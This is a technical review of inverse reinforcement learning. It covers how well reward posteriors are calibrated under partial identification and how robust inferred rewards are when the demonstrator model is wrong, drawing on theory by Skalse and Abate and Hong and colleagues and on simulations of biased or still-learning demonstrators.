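A wrong prior harms calibration much less when the data measure the unknown quantity directly. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, simulated 500,000 studies, each with its own true effect and one noisy measurement of it. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time under a normal prior with half the true variance, and 96.5% of the time under one with double the true variance. By contrast, in the commuter example with equal variances, halving both prior variances would lower the coverage of 95% intervals for r1 to 83%, even with δ known exactly. Doubling them would raise it to more than 99%.

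Analysts sometimes avoid the issue by fixing one unknown, for example by setting r2 = 0. Gustafson and Greenland observe that in problems like this, conventional confidence intervals are Bayesian intervals with an extreme prior that puts all its probability on a single point. Their coverage drops quickly as the true value moves away from that point. Fixing r2 at 0 is harmless when comparing the train with the bus, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the bicycle is added as an option.

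Gustafson and Greenland also recommend using earlier studies to improve the prior. In reward learning this works only if the earlier data are of a different kind. Records of a thousand other commuters choosing between the same train and bus would show how δ varies from person to person, but not how r2 varies. The learner would need records of people choosing between the bus and something of known value.

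### Coverage when the data determine only a set

Economists call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data can narrow it only to a range of values, called the identified set. Suppose the prior makes r1 and r2 independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data fix δ = r1 − r2 at 0.2. The identified set for r1 then runs from 0.2 to 1. The posterior is uniform over this set, so cutting 5% off each end gives a 90% credible interval from 0.24 to 0.96.

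This interval lies strictly inside the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) showed in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, credible sets made up of the most probable values generally leave out parts of the estimated identified set. Frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond its edges because they must achieve their stated coverage for every possible true value. The two kinds of interval normally agree when the quantity is identified and there is plenty of data, but here they disagree even with unlimited data.

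*On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) shows that, as data accumulate, the credible interval settles on a fixed range. Coverage for any one person therefore tends to 0% or 100%, depending on whether that range contains their true value. A commuter with r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 0.3 ends up inside the interval, while one with r1 = 0.22 and r2 = 0.02 ends up outside it, even though the two behave identically. If the prior is right, average coverage is still correct, because 90% intervals fail for exactly 10% of people. But if the household robot's interval excludes the true value for the one family it serves after settling, more demonstrations will not correct it.

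The interval can fail for people whose rewards are not unusual. Gustafson proves that the failure rate is the same whether the identified part of the reward is common or rare under the prior. The quantity of interest need not be extreme either. A commuter with r1 = 0.5 is in the middle of the prior, but if r2 = 0.02, then δ = 0.48 and the interval runs from 0.506 to 0.974, which excludes 0.5. Gustafson found the same in a model of a medical trial in which some patients never take the treatment and others always do. The unidentified quantities were how the first group would have fared with the treatment and the second without it. Many of the failures had average treatment effects near the centre of the prior, because failure depended on a combination of identified and unidentified quantities.

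One remedy is to construct an interval that covers the whole identified set. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) does this for the economists' counterpart of IRL. It starts with a credible set for the choice probabilities, which the data determine, and then collects every parameter value that could produce any probabilities in that set. In the commuter example, if the 90% interval for δ ran from 0.15 to 0.25, the reported range for r1 would be 0.15 to 1. In large samples, such a range contains the true value at least as often as stated, whatever the shape of the prior. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) gives a similar guarantee without a prior on the partially identified quantity, and the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) lists several similar methods.

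The drawback is a wider interval that treats all values in the set alike. Gustafson sees an advantage in the Bayesian approach because it can assign more plausibility to some values than to others, but he notes that Moon and Schorfheide are more guarded. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the credible set together with the estimated identified set and the prior within it. That seems the right practice for reward posteriors too, because readers could then see that the interval from 0.83 to 1.15 for the train depends on the learner's assumptions about the bus.

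### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision, as is often the case in the task where the demonstrations took place. Potential shaping lowers the return of every policy from a starting state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and redistribution does not change expected returns. Two rewards that predict the same Boltzmann behaviour therefore give the same best policy and the same regret for every other policy. A posterior can be very uncertain about the reward for each step and still give precise, calibrated probabilities for regret.

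Optimal demonstrations guarantee less information about the reward. If the commuter takes the train every morning and the learner assumes perfect choice, the learner can infer only that the train is at least as good as the bus. After one morning or ten thousand, the posterior for δ is the prior with the negative values removed. The learner can choose the train correctly, but its estimate of the loss from missing it comes from the prior.

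Skalse and Abate note that an inferred reward that misrepresents the demonstrator's intentions can be acceptable if the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator, but not if the goal is to learn those intentions.

The difference between rewards A and B matters when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks divert the coast road so that it leads to the town. Under reward A, the driver still prefers it by 1 and takes it 73% of the time. Under reward B, the road's only advantage was the beach, so the driver is now indifferent. A learner with even odds between A and B can only average the two predictions. A learner whose prior happened to favour B at 99 to 1 will confidently predict indifference without any relevant evidence.

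Redistribution can do even more harm. In the fishing example, if the chance of a catch rises from 50% to 60%, the trip is still worth 1 under the first pair of rewards but 3 under the second. If the chance falls to 40%, the trip is worth −1 under the second pair. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a general version. Wherever the transition probabilities differ at all between the old environment and the new one, for any chosen expected values in the new one, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly produces them. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Excluding such rewards removes this problem but not the one in the coast road example, where the ambiguity is between the value of an action and the value of a later state.

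New options, like the bicycle, cause the same difficulty because evaluating them requires comparing an old option with something outside the demonstrations. Economists face this problem whenever they predict the effect of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been so high for so long that past data could not show directly how people would respond to a cut. The researchers had to estimate drivers' preferences and calculate the response from those. A reward posterior is most useful in situations like this, where the unidentifiable directions can also change the answer.

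### Evidence from several environments

The learner can settle the question about the coast road by watching the driver during the roadworks. More generally, suppose the learner observes policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments, with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount rates. Cao and colleagues write their formula for each environment and subtract one from the other, which eliminates the reward:

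(1/β) log [ π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s) ] = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, so 20 states and 5 actions give 100 equations in 40 unknowns. The equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough, a condition that Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing". The two policies can come from different people if those people share a reward, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes.

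The remaining constant usually doesn't matter in a task that never ends. It can matter if a new environment lets the person stop for a known payoff, because the learner must then compare that payoff with the value of continuing, which depends on the constant.

Two environments can satisfy the condition and still give very little information. During the full diversion, the driver takes the coast road 73% of the time under reward A and 50% under B. If A is true, the average evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 27 choices. If the road instead leads to the town on only one trip in ten, the two predictions are 73% and 71%, and reaching the same odds takes about 3,000 choices. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that unless the linear equations are well conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

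Extra environments also make the inference depend on the demonstrator model again. If the diversion makes the driver less reliable, with β falling to 0.4, a driver with reward A takes the coast road 60% of the time. A learner that still assumes β = 1 will find that reward B fits these choices better. Given thousands of them, it will wrongly become sure of B, although it was uncertain between A and B before the diversion. In a larger task with more equations than unknowns, a wrong model will often leave no reward that fits both environments, which gives the analyst some protection by showing that there is an error.

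A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Choices on the last step depend only on immediate rewards, so comparing them with earlier choices helps separate immediate rewards from the value of future ones. Kim and co-authors proved in 2021 that this can identify the reward up to a constant in deterministic tasks, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. Identification requires a reward that stays the same over time, a known final payoff and enough variety in the routes a person can take. A piece that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard on every turn fails the last requirement because it always alternates between white and black squares. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from that of every black one therefore never affects its moves.

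Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert. Their method measures how sensitive the expert's policy is to each direction of the reward in each available environment. If the sensitivity is zero, demonstrations in that environment can never inform that direction. After a warm-up in which it cycles through all the environments, the learner picks the one where demonstrations can still reveal the most about the reward. In simulated mazes, a version without the warm-up reached the same worst-case regret with 20 trajectories as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders at random in an open but unsolvable maze reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

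They also tested the rewards learned from 100 trajectories in a varied training set on 1,000 new environments. The worst-case regret was 0.13 with active selection, 0.20 when the learner cycled through the training environments and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. The simulated experts followed the assumed model with a known temperature, so these figures measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

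Villin and colleagues prove a two-term bound on regret in a new environment. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second covers reward directions that matter in the new environment but that no training environment reveals, and it depends on an assumed limit on the size of the reward. More demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce this second term. The assumed limit plays the same role as the prior in a Bayesian analysis.

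### Reporting every reward that fits

A learner can also report all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, as a feasible reward set. For an optimal demonstrator, this is the set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect people who share a reward. Each person has a declared limit ε on how much return their behaviour loses, and the feasible set contains every reward under which each person's loss stays within their limit. This approach requires neither a prior nor a Boltzmann model.

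A commuter who takes the train on 73% of mornings loses 0.27δ on average if the train is better by δ, and 0.73|δ| if the bus is better (δ negative). If the declared limit on this average loss is 0.3, δ can lie anywhere from −0.41 to 1.12. This range includes the true value of 1, but even with unlimited data the learner cannot determine which vehicle the commuter prefers. Adding a second commuter with the same tastes, who takes the train on 95% of mornings and has a limit of 0.06, raises the lower end to −0.06. If the first commuter's limit had been 0.2, the upper end would have been 0.74 and the range would have excluded the true value, so the declared limits replace β as the assumption that can be wrong.

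Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. For rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the set must shrink. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited 50 combinations of state and action, and a newcomer spends 10% of the time in others. A reward of 1/50 for each of the 50 combinations and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the newcomer falls short of the optimum by 0.1/50, or 0.002. If the newcomer's declared limit on this shortfall is below 0.002, the learner can discard that reward.

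One measure of the remaining ambiguity is the largest loss that the truly optimal policy incurs under any reward consistent with the demonstrators' declared limits on their suboptimality. A first bound on this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit. A second is small if the demonstrators vary enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact limit that rules it out, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Both bounds assume that the declared limits exclude none of the target rewards.

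Kim and colleagues also construct datasets for which the first bound can be made arbitrarily small while a maximum-entropy estimator, with each person's β set from the declared limits, keeps a constant error. Maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often, even when other actions are better. Kim and colleagues designed these datasets to demonstrate the failure, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

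The feasible set always contains a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so Kim and colleagues must add conditions to exclude such rewards. To make a single decision, a machine must either weight the rewards in the set, which again requires something like a prior, or guard against the worst of them.

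## Theory of which demonstrator errors leave the inferred reward nearly right

Some errors in the demonstrator model barely affect the inferred reward, while others reverse it. Two research groups have studied which errors matter and reached conclusions that sound opposed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the inferred reward improves steadily as the model does.

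### Errors that preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate treat a demonstrator model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The person actually follows some other function g and has a true reward R*. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R_h under which its model reproduces the person's behaviour, so f(R_h) = g(R*). The model is robust to g if R_h is close enough to R* whatever the true reward is.

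Skalse and Abate (2022) use two definitions of "close enough". The weaker one requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies there in the same order, which matters when a machine can't compute the best policy and must choose among imperfect ones. The rankings agree exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over successor states and positive scaling.

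| Model the learner assumes | People whose optimal policies it gets right | People whose whole ranking it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only those who fit the model | In general, not even those who fit the model |
| Boltzmann | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann demonstrators with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators with any weight on randomness |

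The Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β because a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. It also finds the policy that is best under the true reward for many people who are not Boltzmann-rational. In the earlier example of the rested and tired person, the learner reverses the order of A and B but still infers that both beat the baseline. It therefore gets the best policy right, although it wrongly ranks a policy that takes only A above one that takes only B.

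A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can get the optimal policy wrong if the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. Suppose a driver can go to a beach worth 1 or to a town with ten cafés, each worth 0.5 and reached one step later. With γ = 0.9, the town is worth 0.45, so the beach is better. But a maximum-causal-entropy driver also values having ten options, and with a weight of 1 on entropy will choose the town 82% of the time. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that the town is better.

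*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an article for general readers, ranks the Boltzmann model as the most robust of the three and optimal choice as the least.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

A yes-or-no standard cannot separate small errors from large ones. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two reward functions, is a poor replacement because it does not track how they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives a reward function far from the original but with the same ranking. A reward function made up of tiny numbers is very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

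Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoid both problems. The version that Skalse and Abate use is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ s(R₁) − s(R₂) ‖, with s(R) = c(R) / ‖ c(R) ‖

Here c(R) is the reward function with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution. Replacing R with c(R) removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, and dividing by the norm of c(R) removes the scale. If every policy is equally good under R, then c(R) and s(R) are both zero.

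The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals the sine of half the angle between c(R₁) and c(R₂), so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate's formula gives a distance of 0.71 for perpendicular rewards, although they describe it as about 0.5.

Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between a bus worth 0, a train worth 1 and a bicycle worth 0.75. In this task, c(R) is each reward minus the average of the three. Suppose also that the learner assumes β = 2 when the commuter's β is 1. If it infers all the rewards from choices, it will halve them to 0, 0.5 and 0.375, and the STARC distance from the truth will be 0. If it infers 0.5 for the train but the bicycle's reward is fixed in advance at its true value of 0.75, as in the earlier bicycle example, the distance is 0.28.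 The model's robustness to an error in β therefore depends on the learner being able to rescale all the rewards together.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, when regret is expressed as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret in the environment for which it is computed. EPIC, an earlier distance, lacks this property. It is unaffected by shaping and scaling but not by redistribution, so it can assign nearly its maximum distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically.

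With this measure, Skalse and Abate call a model ε-robust to a given kind of person if R_h always lies within ε of R*. Among other conditions, they also require that any two rewards for which the model predicts the same behaviour lie within ε of each other. They prove that the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are ε-robust to people who act as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own, and to no one else. For ε = 0.1, that reward can differ from c(R*) by about 20% of its size, apart from changes that preserve the ranking. The 20% figure comes from their longer 2024 paper; the original formula gave only 10% because it omitted the factor of ½ in the distance.

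They also found that a small change in behaviour can mean a large change in the inferred reward in any model where the policy varies continuously with the reward. With β = 1, a person who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75%. These two people behave almost identically, but the distance between their rewards is 1.

This failure is less serious than its STARC distance suggests. Choosing the wrong option loses only 0.01, but STARC ignores scale and so treats the error as the largest possible. A Bayesian learner would also need about 160,000 choices before its 95% interval typically excluded zero, and until then the interval would not show which option the person preferred. Skalse and Abate accept that near-zero rewards are unlikely, but they prove that setting a minimum size for reward functions would not help, because a large reward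 function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which does not affect behaviour. The minimum would have to apply to c(R) instead.

### Errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In 2022, they had proved that a wrong discount factor can change the inferred optimal policies, but had supposed that a small error in it would cause only a small error in the reward.

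Suppose someone can go to bed, which is worth 0, or stay up for a film, which gives 37 tonight and −40 tomorrow. On reflection they would use a daily discount factor of γ = 0.95, so staying up is worth 37 − 38 = −1. In the moment they act as if γ were 0.9, which makes staying up worth 37 − 36 = 1, and with β = 1 they stay up 73% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 will infer that staying up is worth 1. The inferred reward is therefore the exact reverse of the true one, and the STARC distance between them is 1.

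Bringing the discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem. If the person acts as though γ were 0.949, rewards of 1,899 tonight and −2,000 tomorrow produce the same reversal.

The general proof uses potential shaping. Adding 0.949x tonight and subtracting x tomorrow doesn't change the value of staying up for a person who discounts by 0.949, but lowers it by 0.001x at a discount factor of 0.95. Since x can be arbitrarily large, two people can behave identically even though their rewards rank policies in opposite orders at 0.95. The learner infers the same reward for both, but their true rewards are at distance 1, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

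The theorem covers every model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, including all three in the table. As long as actions have some effect on what happens next, none of these models is ε-robust to any error in the discount factor for ε below 0.5.

The same holds for errors in the transition dynamics, with redistribution in place of shaping. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person walks on a slippery grid where a step to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for any rightward move. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for a step to the right, so the learner can't tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery grid. If the learner wrongly assumes that every step goes straight, it will conclude that the first reward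 favours going right and the second favours going left. Here the learner is wrong about the environment where it observed the person, whereas in the fishing example the environment itself changed.

These results are worst-case, so one pair of badly confused rewards is enough to break robustness. The results depend on rewards being free to take extreme, nearly cancelling values. If no reward in the film example can exceed 40 in size, acting on a discount factor of 0.949 instead of 0.95 changes the value of staying up by at most 0.04. Some restrictions remove the problem altogether. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't change which policies are optimal.

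A prior could supply such a restriction. Suppose a model is robust on some set of plausible rewards, the true reward belongs to that set with 95% probability, and the learner chooses from the set whenever it can. The guarantee then holds with at least 95% probability. Because the 95% figure comes from the prior, the guarantee may hold with lower probability if the prior is wrong.

### When better models guarantee better rewards

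Hong and colleagues' learner computes a maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward parameters θ, and they measure its error by the squared Euclidean distance from the true parameters. They chose this over regret because people usually infer rewards to use them in new environments, and some environment can always magnify a small difference between the inferred and true rewards. They measure the error in the demonstrator model by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's.

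Their first theorem shows that a small error in the demonstrator model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. This person strongly favours a tiny region around each action in the dataset, but only when the true reward is one that the learner would not infer from those actions.

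In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. Small numbers are better when θ is near 0, and large ones are better when θ is near 1. A person whose θ is almost 0 is a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around one large number. If that number is the only action in the dataset, the learner infers a θ near 1.

Suppose the number is 0.99 and the sliver is 10⁻¹³ wide. The KL divergence is then only about 0.001, but the person chooses an action in the sliver only about once in 17,000 tries. A dataset with many such actions would be even rarer. Coverage is an average over the datasets a person produces, so cases like this hardly affect it. The posterior would also be far less misleading than the point estimate. A single action of 0.99 is only about 2.7 times as likely under a θ near 1 as under one near 0, so a Bayesian learner with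 a flat prior would remain very unsure. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which the error cannot be large:

E ‖ θ̃ − θ* ‖² ≤ (2/c) × E KL( person's policy ‖ assumed policy )

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward and θ* is the true one. The left-hand average is over datasets, and the right-hand average is over the states the person visits, with both policies evaluated at the true reward. The theorem requires both policies to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downward at a rate of at least c.

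With unlimited data, no policy predicts the person's choices better than the person's own, so moving from θ* to the best-fitting reward θ̃ can improve the model's average log-probability by at most the KL divergence. Because the log-probability curves at a rate of at least c, the same move must improve it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ* and θ̃. That squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

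We can check the bound on the earlier example, in which a person prefers A by 1 and chooses with β = 0.5, while the learner assumes β = 1. The KL divergence is 0.028. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, the learner's log-probabilities curve at a rate of at least 0.105, so the squared error is at most 0.53. The actual squared error is 0.25.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the person acts on a wrong discount factor or misjudges the dynamics. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the person's error, but the constants can be enormous. The discount bound is

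KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ]

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the learner's and the person's discount factors. With 5 actions, rewards up to 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it gives a limit of 500. For comparison, a divergence of 0.028 separated choosing A 62% of the time from choosing it 73% of the time.

Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Going up becomes best again above 6 because a different plan makes it worthwhile. In multi-step tasks, the value of an action depends on the best plan that follows it, so this can happen even when the demonstrator is rational.

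### Gridworld, Lunar Lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether a small error in the demonstrator model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Their gridworld experiments used three 8 × 4 maps with walls, lava and a waypoint. Reaching the goal was worth 3, stopping at the waypoint gave 1 for the rest of the trajectory, and lava gave 0. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, and the correct discount factor was 0.98. The learner inferred the goal's value from among 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

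In one set of runs, the simulated person underestimated the chance of an unintended move and so took risky routes to the goal. In another, the person discounted the future too heavily and preferred the nearer waypoint. The learner used exact visit frequencies, so there was no sampling noise. Reward errors were small when the person's policy diverged little from the model's. On one map, reward error and KL divergence both rose faster with the person's error about the dynamics than on the other maps, so the divergence was a better guide to reward error than the size of the dynamics error.

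The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the learner chose from 32 values between 0 and 1. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished training. The researchers drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each condition and again found that reward error grew gradually with model error.

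They then collected trajectories from 10 people playing a version with discrete controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled trajectories and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, both the KL divergence and the reward error fell. They found the same pattern when they kept the model near-optimal and varied the demonstrator instead.

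These results make sudden failures look less likely for ordinary biases, but the tests were fairly easy. Every task had a single unknown number with a limited range. In the main human experiment, the learner's model also moved directly towards the policy used as the truth. A researcher improving a model of real people can't move directly towards the truth in this way, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

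### Why the two sets of results sound opposed

The A-or-B example has a squared error of 0.25 under Hong and colleagues' measure but zero error under STARC. STARC is more useful if the machine will only rank policies in the same environment, while Hong and colleagues' measure also detects the scale error that caused trouble when the bicycle arrived.

The two papers also make different assumptions about identifiability. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. Strong log-concavity also rules out unidentifiable directions, because the likelihood is flat along them, which would make c zero and the bound infinite. Skalse and Abate use those directions to build their counterexamples for the discount factor and the dynamics, so the theorems don't contradict each other. In the film example, the learner could not separate tonight's reward from tomorrow's even with the right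 discount factor, so Hong and colleagues' theorem would not apply if both rewards were unknown.

Skalse and Abate say the identifiability assumption is false in most real cases and call strong log-concavity opaque. The first criticism is fair for unrestricted reward functions, but weaker when a designer has good reason to describe the reward with a few parameters, as in Lunar Lander. The guarantee then depends on having chosen the right parameters.

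### A nearly right reward with the wrong interval

Skalse and Abate analyse which reward the learner infers in the limit of unlimited data, and Hong and colleagues analyse a single best estimate of the reward, so neither studies how wide the posterior is. Hong and colleagues also leave ordinary sampling noise out of their error measure by defining the true parameters as the best fit to the same dataset under the person's real policy.

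A learned reward can be nearly right by both STARC distance and squared error while its credible interval almost never contains the true value. For example, if a person prefers A to B by 1 and chooses with β = 0.95, but the learner assumes β = 1, the learner's estimate of that preference converges to 0.95. The STARC distance is then 0 and the squared error is 0.0025. With a flat prior, the 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time after 1,000 choices, 39% after 10,000 and practically never after 100,000.

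The error equals one posterior standard deviation after about 2,000 choices. A demonstrator model ten times as accurate (β = 0.995) would only delay this to about 200,000 choices.

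## Simulations in which the demonstrator model is wrong on purpose

The theory shows how badly a wrong demonstrator model can mislead an observer, but the worst cases may be rare. Simulations measure the error in particular tasks. The researcher fixes a true reward, generates behaviour from a demonstrator with a known bias, infers the reward using a model that omits the bias, and checks how much posterior probability the true reward receives.

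In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain that they simulated people instead of recruiting them because experimenters cannot assign someone a bias, and real people have a mixture of biases. Experimenters also cannot look up a real person's reward function. They would have to infer it, and a mistake in that inference could hide the error they were testing for. But in a simulation the researcher decides which biases to include and how strong to make them, so these studies cannot show how common or how large such biases are in real people.

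A common score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. It does not measure how wide the posterior is. With 64 equally likely candidates, the prior has a log loss of 4.16. A posterior that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.91, whether it spreads the other 99.9% evenly over the 63 wrong rewards or puts it all on one. A robot would still have reason to ask for help in the first case, but in the second it would act on the wrong reward.

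### Biased planners

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering the Bellman update, which calculates a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the states that follow. Some of the simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some overestimated their control over random events. The main experiment used 20 randomly generated tasks with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. The observer saw up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time and computed the exact posterior.

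An observer who assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 did far worse than one who knew the true bias, and sometimes worse than one who ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior. A uniform prior is the widest possible distribution, so an observer who does worse than that has become more confident in the wrong rewards, though log loss doesn't measure how much more confident.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the posterior's width changes with more data. A person can go to a near reward worth 1 or a far reward worth 4, but plans too few steps ahead to notice the far one and so always goes to the near one. The observer believes that each reward could be worth any whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate pairs of values, and assumes that the person sees both rewards and chooses with β = 1. After one trip, the probability of the true pair falls from 4%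 to 0.4%, but no pair has a probability above 8%, so the posterior is wrong and wide. After 100 trips, the observer is 91% sure that the near reward is worth 4 and the far one is worth 0.

An observer may not need an exact model to avoid this. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who used the Boltzmann assumption. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and heavy discounting, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

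A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely candidate rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the posterior probability of the true reward stayed at about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged normally. This difference raised the typical posterior probability of the true reward to about 50%.

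In the random tasks, every type of bias except one was more informative than optimal behaviour when set to its most informative strength. The exception was modelled on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference harder. The comparison therefore shows what an observer could gain with a very good model of a person, which is much more than a robot can expect to gain from an ordinary user.

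### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is stationary, meaning that their policy doesn't change. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when the demonstrator is still learning the task. Their main task was a 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two rewards, each worth 0 to 4, so there were 25 candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. The demonstrator began with no idea which actions were good and updated its estimates after every trajectory. The observer knew the correct β of 2.

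After 181 trajectories, an observer who treated a learning demonstrator as stationary gave the true reward an average probability of just over 4% across 150 runs. An observer who treated a stationary demonstrator as a learner also barely improved on the prior.

An average just above 4% could mean either that the observer ended most runs as uncertain as it began, or that it became sure of one reward in every run and was right about one time in twenty. Giles and Chan do not report the posterior's width, but the second seems more likely because 181 trajectories contain a lot of evidence, which the likelihood multiplies together.

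The early trajectories misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. In the commuter example, suppose the train is better by 1, but the commuter knows nothing about either option for the first 100 mornings and picks at random, then chooses with β = 1 afterwards. After 200 mornings, an observer who assumes stationarity will typically have a 90% interval from 0.23 to 0.71, which is narrow and excludes 1. More data reduces this error, unlike the error from a wrong β. After 2,000 mornings, the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.02, which includes 1.

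In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann model but uses reward estimates that gradually approach the truth. They prove bounds on the error of an observer who knows β and infers the reward from how often the demonstrator has taken each action. The bounds depend on how fast the demonstrator's errors add up, and the observer's error fades only if the demonstrator learns quickly enough.

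After T choices, a posterior's width is proportional to 1/√T. If the demonstrator's errors all point the same way and their total grows in proportion to √T, the average error shrinks at the same rate as the width, and coverage can stay too low indefinitely. If the total grows faster than √T, coverage can fall to zero even while the estimate converges to the truth.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best but may learn nothing about how much better it is, as with the commuter who takes the train every morning. The width of the posterior then depends on the prior.

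An observer who knows that the demonstrator is learning can do much better, even without knowing exactly how it learns. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, which sets how much the demonstrator relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than its own estimates of future reward. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a posterior probability of at least 20% for any λ it assumed from 0 to 0.8.

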